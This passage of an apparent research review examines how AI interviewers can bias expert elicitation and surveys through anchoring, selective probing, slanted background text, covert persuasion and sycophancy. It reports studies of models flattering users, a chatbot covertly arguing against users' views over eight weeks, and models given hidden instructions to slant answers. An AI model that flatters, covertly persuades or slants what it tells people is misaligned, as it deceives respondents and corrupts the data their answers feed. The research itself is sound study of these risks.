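In this example, multiplying the anchor by ten doubled the answer. If the high anchor had been 500 days and the median answer 36 days, the log index would still be 0.30, but the ordinary index would fall to about 0.05, even though the median answer had moved further. Organisers should choose one form of the index before they see the data.

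### Why a number pulls

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. Mussweiler and colleagues object that this explains only anchors that seem wrong. Someone who hears a plausible number has no reason to adjust, yet plausible numbers also bias estimates.

Their own explanation is selective recall. To compare a quantity with a number, people look for reasons why the number might be right, and those reasons are still on their minds when they make an estimate. In one experiment, people judged whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, or more or less than 20,000. Afterwards, those who had considered the higher price were faster to recognise words like "Mercedes", and those who had considered the lower price were faster with words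 like "VW". If this is how anchoring works, asking experts for their reasons won't reveal it, because an expert reminded of slow recoveries will give a high estimate and support it with good examples.

People may also anchor on a number because they are learning from it. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who mentions a number usually has a reason to, so a listener may sensibly treat it as a hint. This can't explain why people anchor on numbers they believe are random, but it probably explains part of the anchoring that occurs when a knowledgeable interviewer mentions a number.

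*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found results that fit insufficient adjustment, or noise in people's judgements, better than selective recall. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) also favour the adjustment explanation, but argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that stopping early can be a reasonable way to save effort. In their experiments, people adjusted less when taking longer was penalised and more when errors were. However, the metastudy found that incentives had little or no effect on anchoring, so paying experts for accuracy may not reduce it much.

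### When a number is evidence

An expert who hears that forty comparable hospitals took a median of 20 days to recover should move towards 20. Her answer is then better informed, but an anchoring index would wrongly count the change as bias. Jhang's design can separate learning from bias. It presents the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random number generator or as coming from a reliable source, then compares the anchoring indices for the two conditions. Jhang's subjects were language models, but the method should work with people. If respondents moved just as far towards the number when they were told it was random, they weren't learning from it. The metastudy found smaller effects for less informative anchors, which suggests that learning accounts for some ordinary anchoring.

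A number can also carry information that the expert can't weigh. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged images with advice from an AI, which recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21". The study suggests that people may not treat such advice as evidence of known strength. An expert is in the same position when an AI interviewer remarks, "I'd expect it to take longer".

Even good evidence can make a panel less accurate if everyone moves towards the same number. Suppose ten experts and a model each make an estimate, with independent errors of variance 1. An expert who moves halfway to the model's estimate cuts her error variance to 0.5. But if all ten do so, the variance of their average is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.275, compared with 0.1 if they had never seen the model's estimate. The panel becomes less accurate even though each expert improves, because all ten now share part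 of the model's error and averaging doesn't reduce it. If the organisers had withheld the model's estimate from the experts and counted it as an eleventh, the variance would have been about 0.09.

Real experts read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the damage would usually be smaller. In this example, showing everyone the estimate would help slightly if the experts' errors had a correlation above about 0.26. Adding the model's estimate afterwards would still be better, since the organisers could then decide how much weight to give it.

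### Where an AI interviewer introduces numbers

| Source of the number | Example | Is it evidence? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | "Say your median is 20 days" | No | Use a different kind of quantity, in different units |
| Suggested range | "Somewhere between 10 and 30 days?" | Only if the range has a known source | Let the expert set the range |
| Base rate | "Similar hospitals took about 20 days" | Yes, if the cases are real and comparable | Give it with its source, after a first answer |
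| Other experts' answers | "Most of the panel said 15 to 25" | Yes, if the others know different things | Show them after private answers |
| Read-back of a fitted curve | "This implies a 5% chance of more than 46 days" | No, it restates the expert's answers and adds the analyst's choice of curve | Ask for the probability before revealing the curve's |
| The model's own estimate | "I would have said 25" | Perhaps, if its accuracy on such questions is known | Withhold it until the final answers are in |

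Some evidence supports basing worked examples on a different kind of quantity from the one the expert will estimate. Mussweiler and colleagues report that comparing the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a number affected people's estimates of its height more than their estimates of its width. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports smaller effects, or none, when the anchor measures something different from the quantity being estimated. So a model that needs to explain a median to a hospital consultant could use house prices as its example.

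Human facilitators make the same mistakes. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a facilitator who states an average risk of blood clots from a new drug, which the expert then merely adjusts. But a model that writes its own questions can introduce a different number in every interview. It can also state an invented base rate as fluently as a real one, which would mislead an expert who trusted it.

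### Predictions pull harder than facts

In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) tested anchoring in a mobile game whose players predict things like stock prices and flight times. The study covered 62 questions and 549 players, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Everyone saw one hint and could unlock a second, which randomly showed either a high or a low figure. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, one group saw the longest flight time of the past ten days (6 hours 51 minutes) and the other saw the shortest (6 hours 23 minutes).

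Both figures were true, but the two groups' answers moved apart. The average anchoring index was 0.61, compared with 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's original work. Part of this is presumably learning, since past flight times are some evidence about the next flight. But neither group had good reason to think its own extreme was the more informative one.

In 12 further questions, the second hint was a made-up forecast by a member of the game's staff. For example, some players saw that "Sally" expected a share price of $60.31, while others saw $57.81. These forecasts consistently pulled players' answers toward them more strongly than the facts did. Players who saw them also agreed with one another more, which in an expert panel could easily be mistaken for well-founded confidence.

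Yasseri and Reher did not present the same number as both a fact and a forecast, so the questions may explain some of the difference. Players had no reason to think that Sally knew more than they did. An AI interviewer has a better reputation, so its estimate might anchor people more strongly than Sally's did.

### Forecasting with a model's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 members of the public a chatbot to consult while they forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December 2023. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like an exceptionally accurate forecaster. Another used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used a weaker chatbot that was told not to give forecasts. When asked directly, the overconfident version overestimated the number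 of migrants by 471%, and the first version overestimated it by 20%.

| Average error (lower is better) | Control | Good assistant | Deliberately poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group medians, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

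Bad advice appeared to help as much as good advice only because of one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Many people seem to have confused computing power with the price of bitcoin. The assistant that gave bad advice led its users to much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth.

Without that question, the poor assistant still reduced the average individual's error but nearly doubled the error of the group median. A likely explanation is that any sensible-looking number stops people from guessing wildly. Wild guesses greatly increase the average error but barely affect the median, while shifting everyone's estimates in the same direction moves the median too. Experts seldom guess wildly about their own field, so an expert panel might see little reduction in individual error and still end up with a median that is just as distorted.

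Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about group accuracy, partly because they dropped the bitcoin question after seeing the data. They also had no group without a chatbot and didn't ask people for a forecast before they consulted the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much any individual's forecast changed.

Other studies measure that movement as the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the advice and the first estimate. Someone who says 12, hears 30 and ends at 18 has given the advice a weight of 6/18, or one third. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and cites a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of about 0.54 on average.

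Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an estimate from an AI image detector (not a language model) beside them. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of the assisted judgements, experts changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

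The statistical model probably overstates the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and an expert's second look at an image both partly track the truth, so they would agree somewhat even if the expert ignored the AI. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much. Rosbach and colleagues also note that a weight of about one half is reasonable for honest, independent advice. By that standard, the pathologists relied on the AI a sensible amount on average, but they failed to notice when it was wrong.

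### Does expertise protect?

Classic studies suggest that professionals are also susceptible to anchoring. In an experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents received a ten-page booklet about a house, with a listing price of either $65,900 or $83,900. The agents who saw the higher price valued the house more highly. This was partly reasonable, because a listing price normally reflects somebody's knowledge of the house.

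Englich and Mussweiler gave the file of a rape case to judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. A computer science student in the role of prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, an anchoring index of about 0.36, which is the same as for the wheel of fortune. The demand influenced law students to a similar degree.

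More recent studies have mostly found that expertise reduces anchoring. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people, reported in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, Mayer and Rebholz trained some participants in a visual estimation task before showing anchors. The trained participants were less anchored than the others. The metastudy found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the subject, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But Yasseri and Reher found no clear evidence that players with a good track record were less anchored.

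These results are consistent with each other if knowledge of the particular quantity, rather than professional standing, protects people from anchoring. A trained participant has practised the exact task, but a judge cannot learn the correct sentence from experience. Organisers consult experts about quantities that nobody has measured, so their experts are probably more like the judges. The studies covered here include no test of this with an AI interviewer and a real panel.

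The precision of the number may matter too. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, earlier research found that more precise prices anchored amateurs more strongly, but that extreme precision, such as a house listed at €978,781.63, could backfire with experts. A model that offers "23.7 days" might therefore lose an expert's trust, but the metastudy found little or no effect of precision, so this is not a reliable safeguard.

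### A model as a straw man

The statistician John Paul Gosling proposed in September 2025 that a language model could serve as a "straw man" expert in a SHELF workshop. The model would give an estimate for the human experts to criticise or compare with their own, but wouldn't replace any of them. Gosling tested ten models on two questions, the length of the largest living giant squid and the effect of cleaner air on deaths in the UK. Each model answered each question five times and had to use only a dossier of evidence like the one human experts would get.

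All ten models gave reasonable and coherent first answers. When the procedure required them to check their work, about half sometimes revised their numbers in ways that contradicted their reasoning. One model regularly wrote more than 20,000 words, far too much to read during a workshop.

A straw-man estimate from the model could be useful when a panel agrees too quickly, because experts who may hesitate to attack a senior colleague's estimate don't need to be polite about a model's. It could also draw attention to something in the dossier that the panel had overlooked.

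The number itself is harder to justify. A weight of one half makes sense for independent advice, but a model that has read only the experts' own dossier adds little independent evidence. The choice of model would also matter. The models' median estimates for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, so if experts gave the straw man a weight of 0.3, switching from the lowest model to the highest would move their answers by 1.8 metres. Organisers could avoid most of this by showing the model's arguments without its estimate, though arguments can also steer a discussion.

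Gosling recognises the risk of anchoring and suggests hiding the language model's output until the experts have made their first judgements. This is enough if the analysis uses those first judgements. But SHELF and IDEA both use judgements that the experts reach after discussion, so an estimate shown in between would still affect the result. In Cooke's classical model, the organisers can wait until every expert has finished before comparing their judgements with the language model's, so the comparison cannot anchor them.

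A model's estimate can also do harm when it matches an expert's own. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites studies in which advice close to a person's own estimate made them more confident while barely changing the estimate. An expert who sees that the model's median matches hers might narrow her range, although she has learned only that the model reached the same conclusion from the same dossier. To detect this, organisers would need to compare the widths of experts' ranges before and after they see the model's estimate, as well as the medians.

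### How well the remedies work

Many facilitators warn experts about anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues report that warnings don't reduce the effect, even when people know which way the anchor will pull them. The meta-analysis and the metastudy find that debiasing reduces anchoring, but debiasing includes more than warnings. Mussweiler and colleagues also cite an experiment on price estimates in which people counteracted the anchor by considering the opposite. An AI interviewer could easily prompt experts to do this by asking why the true value might be far from any number already mentioned. If the selective recall theory is wrong, this may help less than that experiment suggests.

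Little evidence supports SHELF's practice of asking for both bounds before a best guess. The practice does not counter the effect of a number the interviewer has already mentioned, and the bounds could become anchors themselves, for example by drawing the median towards the middle of the range. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, asked cancer specialists for a lowest, a highest and then a most likely value, but did not test this order against any other. Only six specialists completed the task, so such a test would hardly have been feasible.

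Grigore and colleagues also put a "cooling off" period between two methods of asking the same questions. During this period they asked the specialists about their past experience, hoping to push the earlier numbers out of short-term memory. This seems unlikely to have worked, because Mussweiler found anchoring a week after people had considered a number, and the metastudy found that a page break between anchor and estimate made little difference.

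Recording each expert's private answer before the interviewer supplies a number has the best logical support, since the number can't influence an answer already given. An anchor in the worked example or in the question itself would still influence that first answer. This method also doesn't keep the final answer independent, since the general practitioners moved about halfway to the AI's advice. But with both answers on record, an analyst can see how far each expert moved and can go back to the first answers if the number turns out to be wrong.

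## How question wording and follow-up questions shift opinions

An interviewer can shift an answer without mentioning a number. Question wording and the choice of follow-ups affect what people think about as they answer, and many people form their opinion only then. Nearly all the evidence comes from members of the public answering political questions.

### How an answer forms

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, describe a widely accepted theory that divides answering a question into four steps. Suppose a survey asks a resident whether her city should ban cars from its centre. She first interprets the question, which includes deciding whether "cars" covers taxis. She then recalls relevant things, such as the noise outside her office and her father's trouble walking. Next she weighs these and reaches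 a judgement. Finally she reports it by picking an option, perhaps one milder than her real view if she thinks the interviewer disapproves.

The political scientist John Zaller calls the things a person recalls when answering a question "considerations". Blumenau (2025) explains Zaller's theory in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*: people hold many considerations that may conflict, and they usually answer from the one or two that come to mind first.

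Suppose the resident has ten considerations, six for the ban (+1 each) and four against it (−1 each), and her answer is the average of those she recalls. If she recalls two at random, her answer averages 0.2, slightly in favour, with a standard deviation of 0.65 between occasions. If a neutral "Anything else?" leads her to recall four instead, the average is still 0.2, but the standard deviation falls to 0.40.

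Now suppose the interviewer asks "What about the shops?" and she recalls one consideration against the ban and two others at random. Her answer then averages −0.11, so she has gone from slightly in favour to slightly against, although the interviewer made no argument and told her nothing new.

Other psychologists think that people form opinions by intuition and come up with reasons for them afterwards. If so, a question about shops would change her explanation more than her answer.

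### Leading questions, selective probes and giving reasons

Suppose the resident says the ban "might be nice", and the interviewer replies, "Given how much cleaner the air would be, how strongly would you support it?" This question is leading because it assumes that the air would be much cleaner and that she supports the ban. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on AI interviewing, counts a question as leading if it "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response", so praising her answer would be leading too.

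Selective probing is harder to spot. The resident says, "It would be quieter, but the shops might suffer." The interviewer asks what worries her about the shops, asks her to say more about that, then repeats the survey question. Neither probe is leading, since she raised the shops herself, but she has spent two minutes thinking about the shops and none about the noise. A check that looks at one question at a time, like the one in *SparkMe*, would probably pass both probes. Detecting the pattern would require comparing the topics the interviewer followed up on with those it ignored, preferably over many interviews.

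Giving reasons might also change an answer. Suppose the resident picks "somewhat agree" and the interviewer asks only "Why?" She lists three reasons, decides her case is stronger than she had thought, and picks "agree" when the question comes up again. This is an interviewer effect, but it counts as steering only if it moves people towards one side on average.

### The Ohio State and Houston experiment

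In December 2024, Austin and colleagues recruited 2,243 American adults to test whether an AI interview changes people's answers. One question asked how much participants agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally "if certain requirements are met". The other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. Both had seven answer options. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups.

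| Group | What people did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Closed only | Picked an option |
| Fixed "why" | Picked an option, then answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| AI after | Picked an option, then had an AI interview |
| AI before | Answered an open question, had an AI interview, then picked an option |
| AI only | Answered an open question and had an AI interview |

Later in the survey, after questions about politics and personality, everyone answered both closed questions. This was the second time for four of the groups.

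The interviewer's prompt instructed the model to probe for specific reasons, judge how strongly respondents held their opinions, and find out whether counter-arguments might change their minds. If someone was neutral, the model was to find out which way they leaned. It was also to pay attention to emotion and tone, and to continue until it had a complete account of the person's views. But it could ask at most three follow-up questions, one at a time, and none could be leading.

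The model was a fairly well-behaved interviewer overall, but it had a lot to fit into three questions and broke at least one rule in about half the interviews. In more than 95% of those interviews, it asked two questions at once. A second model flagged "pushback" against the respondent's opinion in about 5% of all interviews, and the researchers thought even that figure was probably too high.

People who talked to the AI first were more favourable to letting immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), than the three groups that started with the closed question. There was no such difference on tariffs, but the tariff data are less complete. Of those who talked to the AI first, 16% didn't finish that part, compared with 3% of the closed-only group, probably because a "next" button appeared too early.

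When the interview came after the closed question, more people later changed their answer. The table compares the AI-after and fixed "why" groups with people who answered only the closed questions. Extremity is the distance between an answer and the middle option. The table shows how much more it grew in those two groups between the first answer and the second.

| Difference from the closed-only group (95% interval) | Fixed "why" | AI after |
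|---|---|---|
| Changed their immigration answer, percentage points | 6 (2 to 11) | 13 (9 to 18) |
| Changed their tariff answer, percentage points | 3 (−1 to 7) | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Extremity on immigration, scale of −3 to 3 | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Extremity on tariffs, scale of −3 to 3 | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

The changes in extremity are tiny. An increase of 0.064 would result if about six more people in every hundred moved one step towards an end of the scale.

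### How much of this is due to AI?

The experiment gives little reason to attribute the more extreme opinions to AI. On immigration, one fixed question had nearly the same effect as the interview, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. On tariffs, the interview's effect was nearly twice that of the fixed question, but the intervals overlap by more than half their width, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a press summary, presents the slight polarisation as an effect of talking to the AI and omits the result for the fixed question.

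There is better evidence that the AI interview made people change their answers. Its effect was larger than the fixed question's by 7 percentage points on immigration and 5 on tariffs. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts these differences at 2 to 12 points and 1 to 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the AI could ask three questions, while the fixed version had one, and the AI was also prompted to explore counter-arguments. Three fixed questions, including "What might change your mind?", might have had the same effect. Testing this would have required another group.

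The 0.35-point shift is the hardest result to interpret because the AI-before group differed from the others in three ways. They started with an open question, had the interview, and then read that they had now "thought it through" and were asked to summarize their thoughts. No group answered a fixed open question before the closed one, so the experiment can't separate the AI's contribution from the rest.

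In Blumenau's experiment, a survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK, half wrote down their reasons before giving their opinions on six political issues. This had almost no effect on how stable their opinions were between two waves, or on how much people disagreed with one another. Writing out reasons alone therefore seems to do little to settle or polarise opinion. But neither measure would have changed if giving reasons had moved everybody half a point in the same direction, so Blumenau's main results can't rule out a shift in the average like the one on immigration.

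The wording of the immigration question may explain the shift. The question doesn't specify the "certain requirements", and in two of the transcripts that Austin and colleagues print, the AI began its follow-up by asking which requirements the person had in mind. Someone who has just named a clean criminal record and a steady job may read the statement as including those conditions, and agree more readily. The tariff question has no such clause, and answers to it didn't change. Probing for counter-arguments is a less likely cause. The average respondent already favoured letting immigrants stay, so even-handed probing should have lowered support.

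If this explanation is right, the interview changed how people understood the question more than what they thought about immigration, and the later answer may be more informative. The explanation is a guess that fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it. Austin and colleagues say researchers have no clear way to tell whether the quick answer or the considered one reflects the "true" attitude.

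Whether the AI interview came before or after the closed question affected which reasons people gave. The researchers sorted people's explanations into 41 reasons, and 22% of these differed clearly in frequency between the two orders, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For example, supporters of tariffs talked more about domestic production when the interview came second, and more about protecting jobs when it came first.

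The AI also drew more definite positions from people who were neutral on tariffs, while neutral people who got the fixed question more often wrote that they didn't know enough. This result is tentative because only 161 people were neutral. The prompt had told the AI to seek definite positions, though, and an AI interviewing experts with the same instruction might turn an honest "I don't know" into a weak opinion.

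Four respondents complained that the AI was biased. One of them strongly opposed letting immigrants stay, and the AI asked about possible exceptions in three messages in a row. Austin and colleagues found little or no sign that it had asked these four tougher questions than it asked anyone else. Their conclusion seems fair, since in another interview the AI asked a supporter when they would not let someone stay. But respondents see only their own interview, so being asked three times about the other side can feel like pressure even if the interviewer does it to everyone.

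Leib Litman, who co-wrote the study, works at CloudResearch, the company whose interview platform the study used. His job there doesn't seem to have kept criticism out of the paper, which reports the platform's failures in detail.

### The summary miscounted the reasons

Austin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to summarize all the interviews on one side of an issue by listing the main reasons and how common each was. They then had the model label every interview separately and counted the labels. In a check of 300 labels, four were clearly wrong and 16 were doubtful, so the counts are fairly reliable. The table shows part of one summary, which the researchers chose at random, of interviews with people who wanted to let immigrants stay.

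| Reason | GPT-4o's description | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants contribute to the economy | High | 44% |
| Families and humanitarian concerns | High | 14% |
| No criminal record | Medium | 49% |
| Moral and ethical concerns | Medium | 30% |
| A simpler legal process | Low | 14% |

More than three times as many people mentioned the absence of a criminal record as mentioned family concerns, but the model ranked family concerns higher. It described the reasons well. It may have picked out arguments that sounded important, but the study didn't test why the estimates were wrong.

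In a Delphi panel, a mistake like this could influence the answers in the next round. For example, the organisers might write in their summary that most of the panel was worried about backups when only one in seven had mentioned them. They can easily avoid this by counting labelled answers, as the researchers did.

### Slant that nobody intended

Interviewers often have to give some background, and background written by a model can be slanted even when every fact in it is correct. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher. Everyone then gave opinions on related issues, such as when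 strikes are appropriate.

On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57. Readers of summaries deliberately given a liberal slant averaged 3.67, so the ordinary summaries moved people about half as far as the liberal ones. Readers of summaries with a conservative slant averaged 3.36.

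The experiment shows that two accurate accounts of the same event can produce different opinions. It measured only the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was biased and Wikipedia neutral. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell says that such effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test whether they compound, because it measured opinions only once.

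In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known political topics with either a neutral version of GPT-3.5 or one deliberately given a liberal or conservative slant. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version had the unintended effect of moving members of both parties in a liberal direction.

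The researchers created the slanted versions by adding a hidden instruction to everything the participants typed. Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, quotes one: "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." In a second task, participants divided a city's budget, showed the model their allocation and then revised it. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut spending on education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model cut spending on public safety by 6.6 points and raised spending on education by 5.0.

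The models differed in framing, meaning which aspects of the issue their messages covered, but not clearly in persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. The conservative model's messages covered safety and veterans who had made sacrifices, while the liberal model's covered fairness and vulnerable residents. This is what Zaller's theory would predict, but nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so framing can't fully explain the shift in opinions.

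Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't recognise the bias. The groups were small, so recognising the bias may still reduce the shift a little. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, respondents rated the AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, but people who fail to notice a slant would presumably rate a slanted interviewer that way too.

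### Deliberate persuasion

Models shift opinions most when researchers instruct them to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved it by about 8 points.

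The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters the researchers had coached. Across the groups in two of the experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims explained less (75%), and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

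Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views while they used it for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

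One open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) for eight weeks of covert argument.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page to encourage it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments, which were brief asides in chats about other things, the effect was only about a fifth of that of an open conversation about the policy. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up over time, which is some evidence against Karell's worry about compounding, though for a different kind of influence.

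### From persuasion to interviews

The table puts some of these results on a common scale by dividing each shift by the standard deviation of people's answers.

| What people experienced | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o's ordinary history summaries instead of Wikipedia's (Shu and colleagues) | 0.14 |
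| A set conversation about social media with a slanted chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| An open question and AI interview before the immigration question (Austin and colleagues) | about 0.18 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 |

The studies used different topics and people, so small differences between rows mean little. The figure for the immigration interview could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.29, and nobody knows how much of it is due to the AI.

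The 21-point result from the persuasion experiments should not be applied to opinion surveys. In those experiments, the model was instructed to argue for a position to a willing listener. In an ordinary interview, the model has no position to defend and the respondent should do most of the talking. If AI is persuasive because of the number of claims it makes, an interviewer that asks short questions lacks its main means of persuasion.

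The 1-point result also doesn't show that a slanted interviewer would have little effect. The covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention the economy, but an interviewer chooses the topic and can ask about it for half an hour. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to an interview with a slanted model, though its chatbot was meant to inform people, not question them. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it positively or to give both sides. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

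Fading is also less reassuring for a survey than for an election. A voter may have forgotten the conversation by polling day, but a survey records the answer within minutes, when the influence is probably strongest. The shifted answer stays in the data even if the respondent returns to her old opinion the next morning.

None of these experiments asked experts to estimate an uncertain quantity, so any conclusion about expert elicitation is an inference. An expert who knows a question well has more considerations to draw on, so a single probe may matter less to her, but she still has to recall them. If a model asks the hospital consultant what could slow the recovery from a cyber attack, follows up twice, and never asks what could speed it up, she will probably give a longer estimate, much as she would after hearing a high anchor.

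## Sycophancy and the respondent's tendency to agree

An interviewer can also influence people by how it reacts to their answers. Language models tend to agree with, flatter or validate the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Many respondents show acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever someone proposes. When the two combine in an interview, a weak answer and a poor summary of it can both go uncorrected, because the model accepts the answer and the respondent accepts the summary.

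### Why models agree with people

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then trains on example conversations that show good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that preference training rewards agreement because people like it. Early studies support this explanation. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in five assistants. Sharma's group also found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

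Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether preference training causes sycophancy, using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The team gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The earlier training on example conversations seems to matter more. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating people who ask for advice, it raised scores from 41–53% to about 75–84%.

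Human approval could still be the original cause, because developers often take example answers from older chatbots, which may have had preference training. Either way, a research team that trains its own interviewer on sample interviews should check whether the interviewers in those samples praise people.

### How common it is in current models

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the test cases came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that the models judged the writer not at fault in 51% of cases where the forum had blamed them.

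Newer models have the same tendency. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model gave, on average, more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has not clearly risen or fallen since 2024, and letting three of the models reason for longer made little difference.

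Instructions help more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time, depending on the topic, where 50% would be neutral. Prompting the model to put accuracy before agreement reduced the rate from 72% to 55% on one topic.

### What agreement does to confidence

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a model. On a seven-point scale, those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got a version designed not to be sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain and more extreme and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out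 that ordinary models, without special instructions, had no effect on attitudes in those experiments.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a model. The model gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the choices to move apart. People also became more confident, which was partly justified because they did better on questions with a correct answer.

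This is less reassuring for interviews than for advice. The choices moved closer together when the model stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. An interviewer is supposed to do neither, so an expert would get the model's approval without the information that made up for it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, the benefit almost disappeared.

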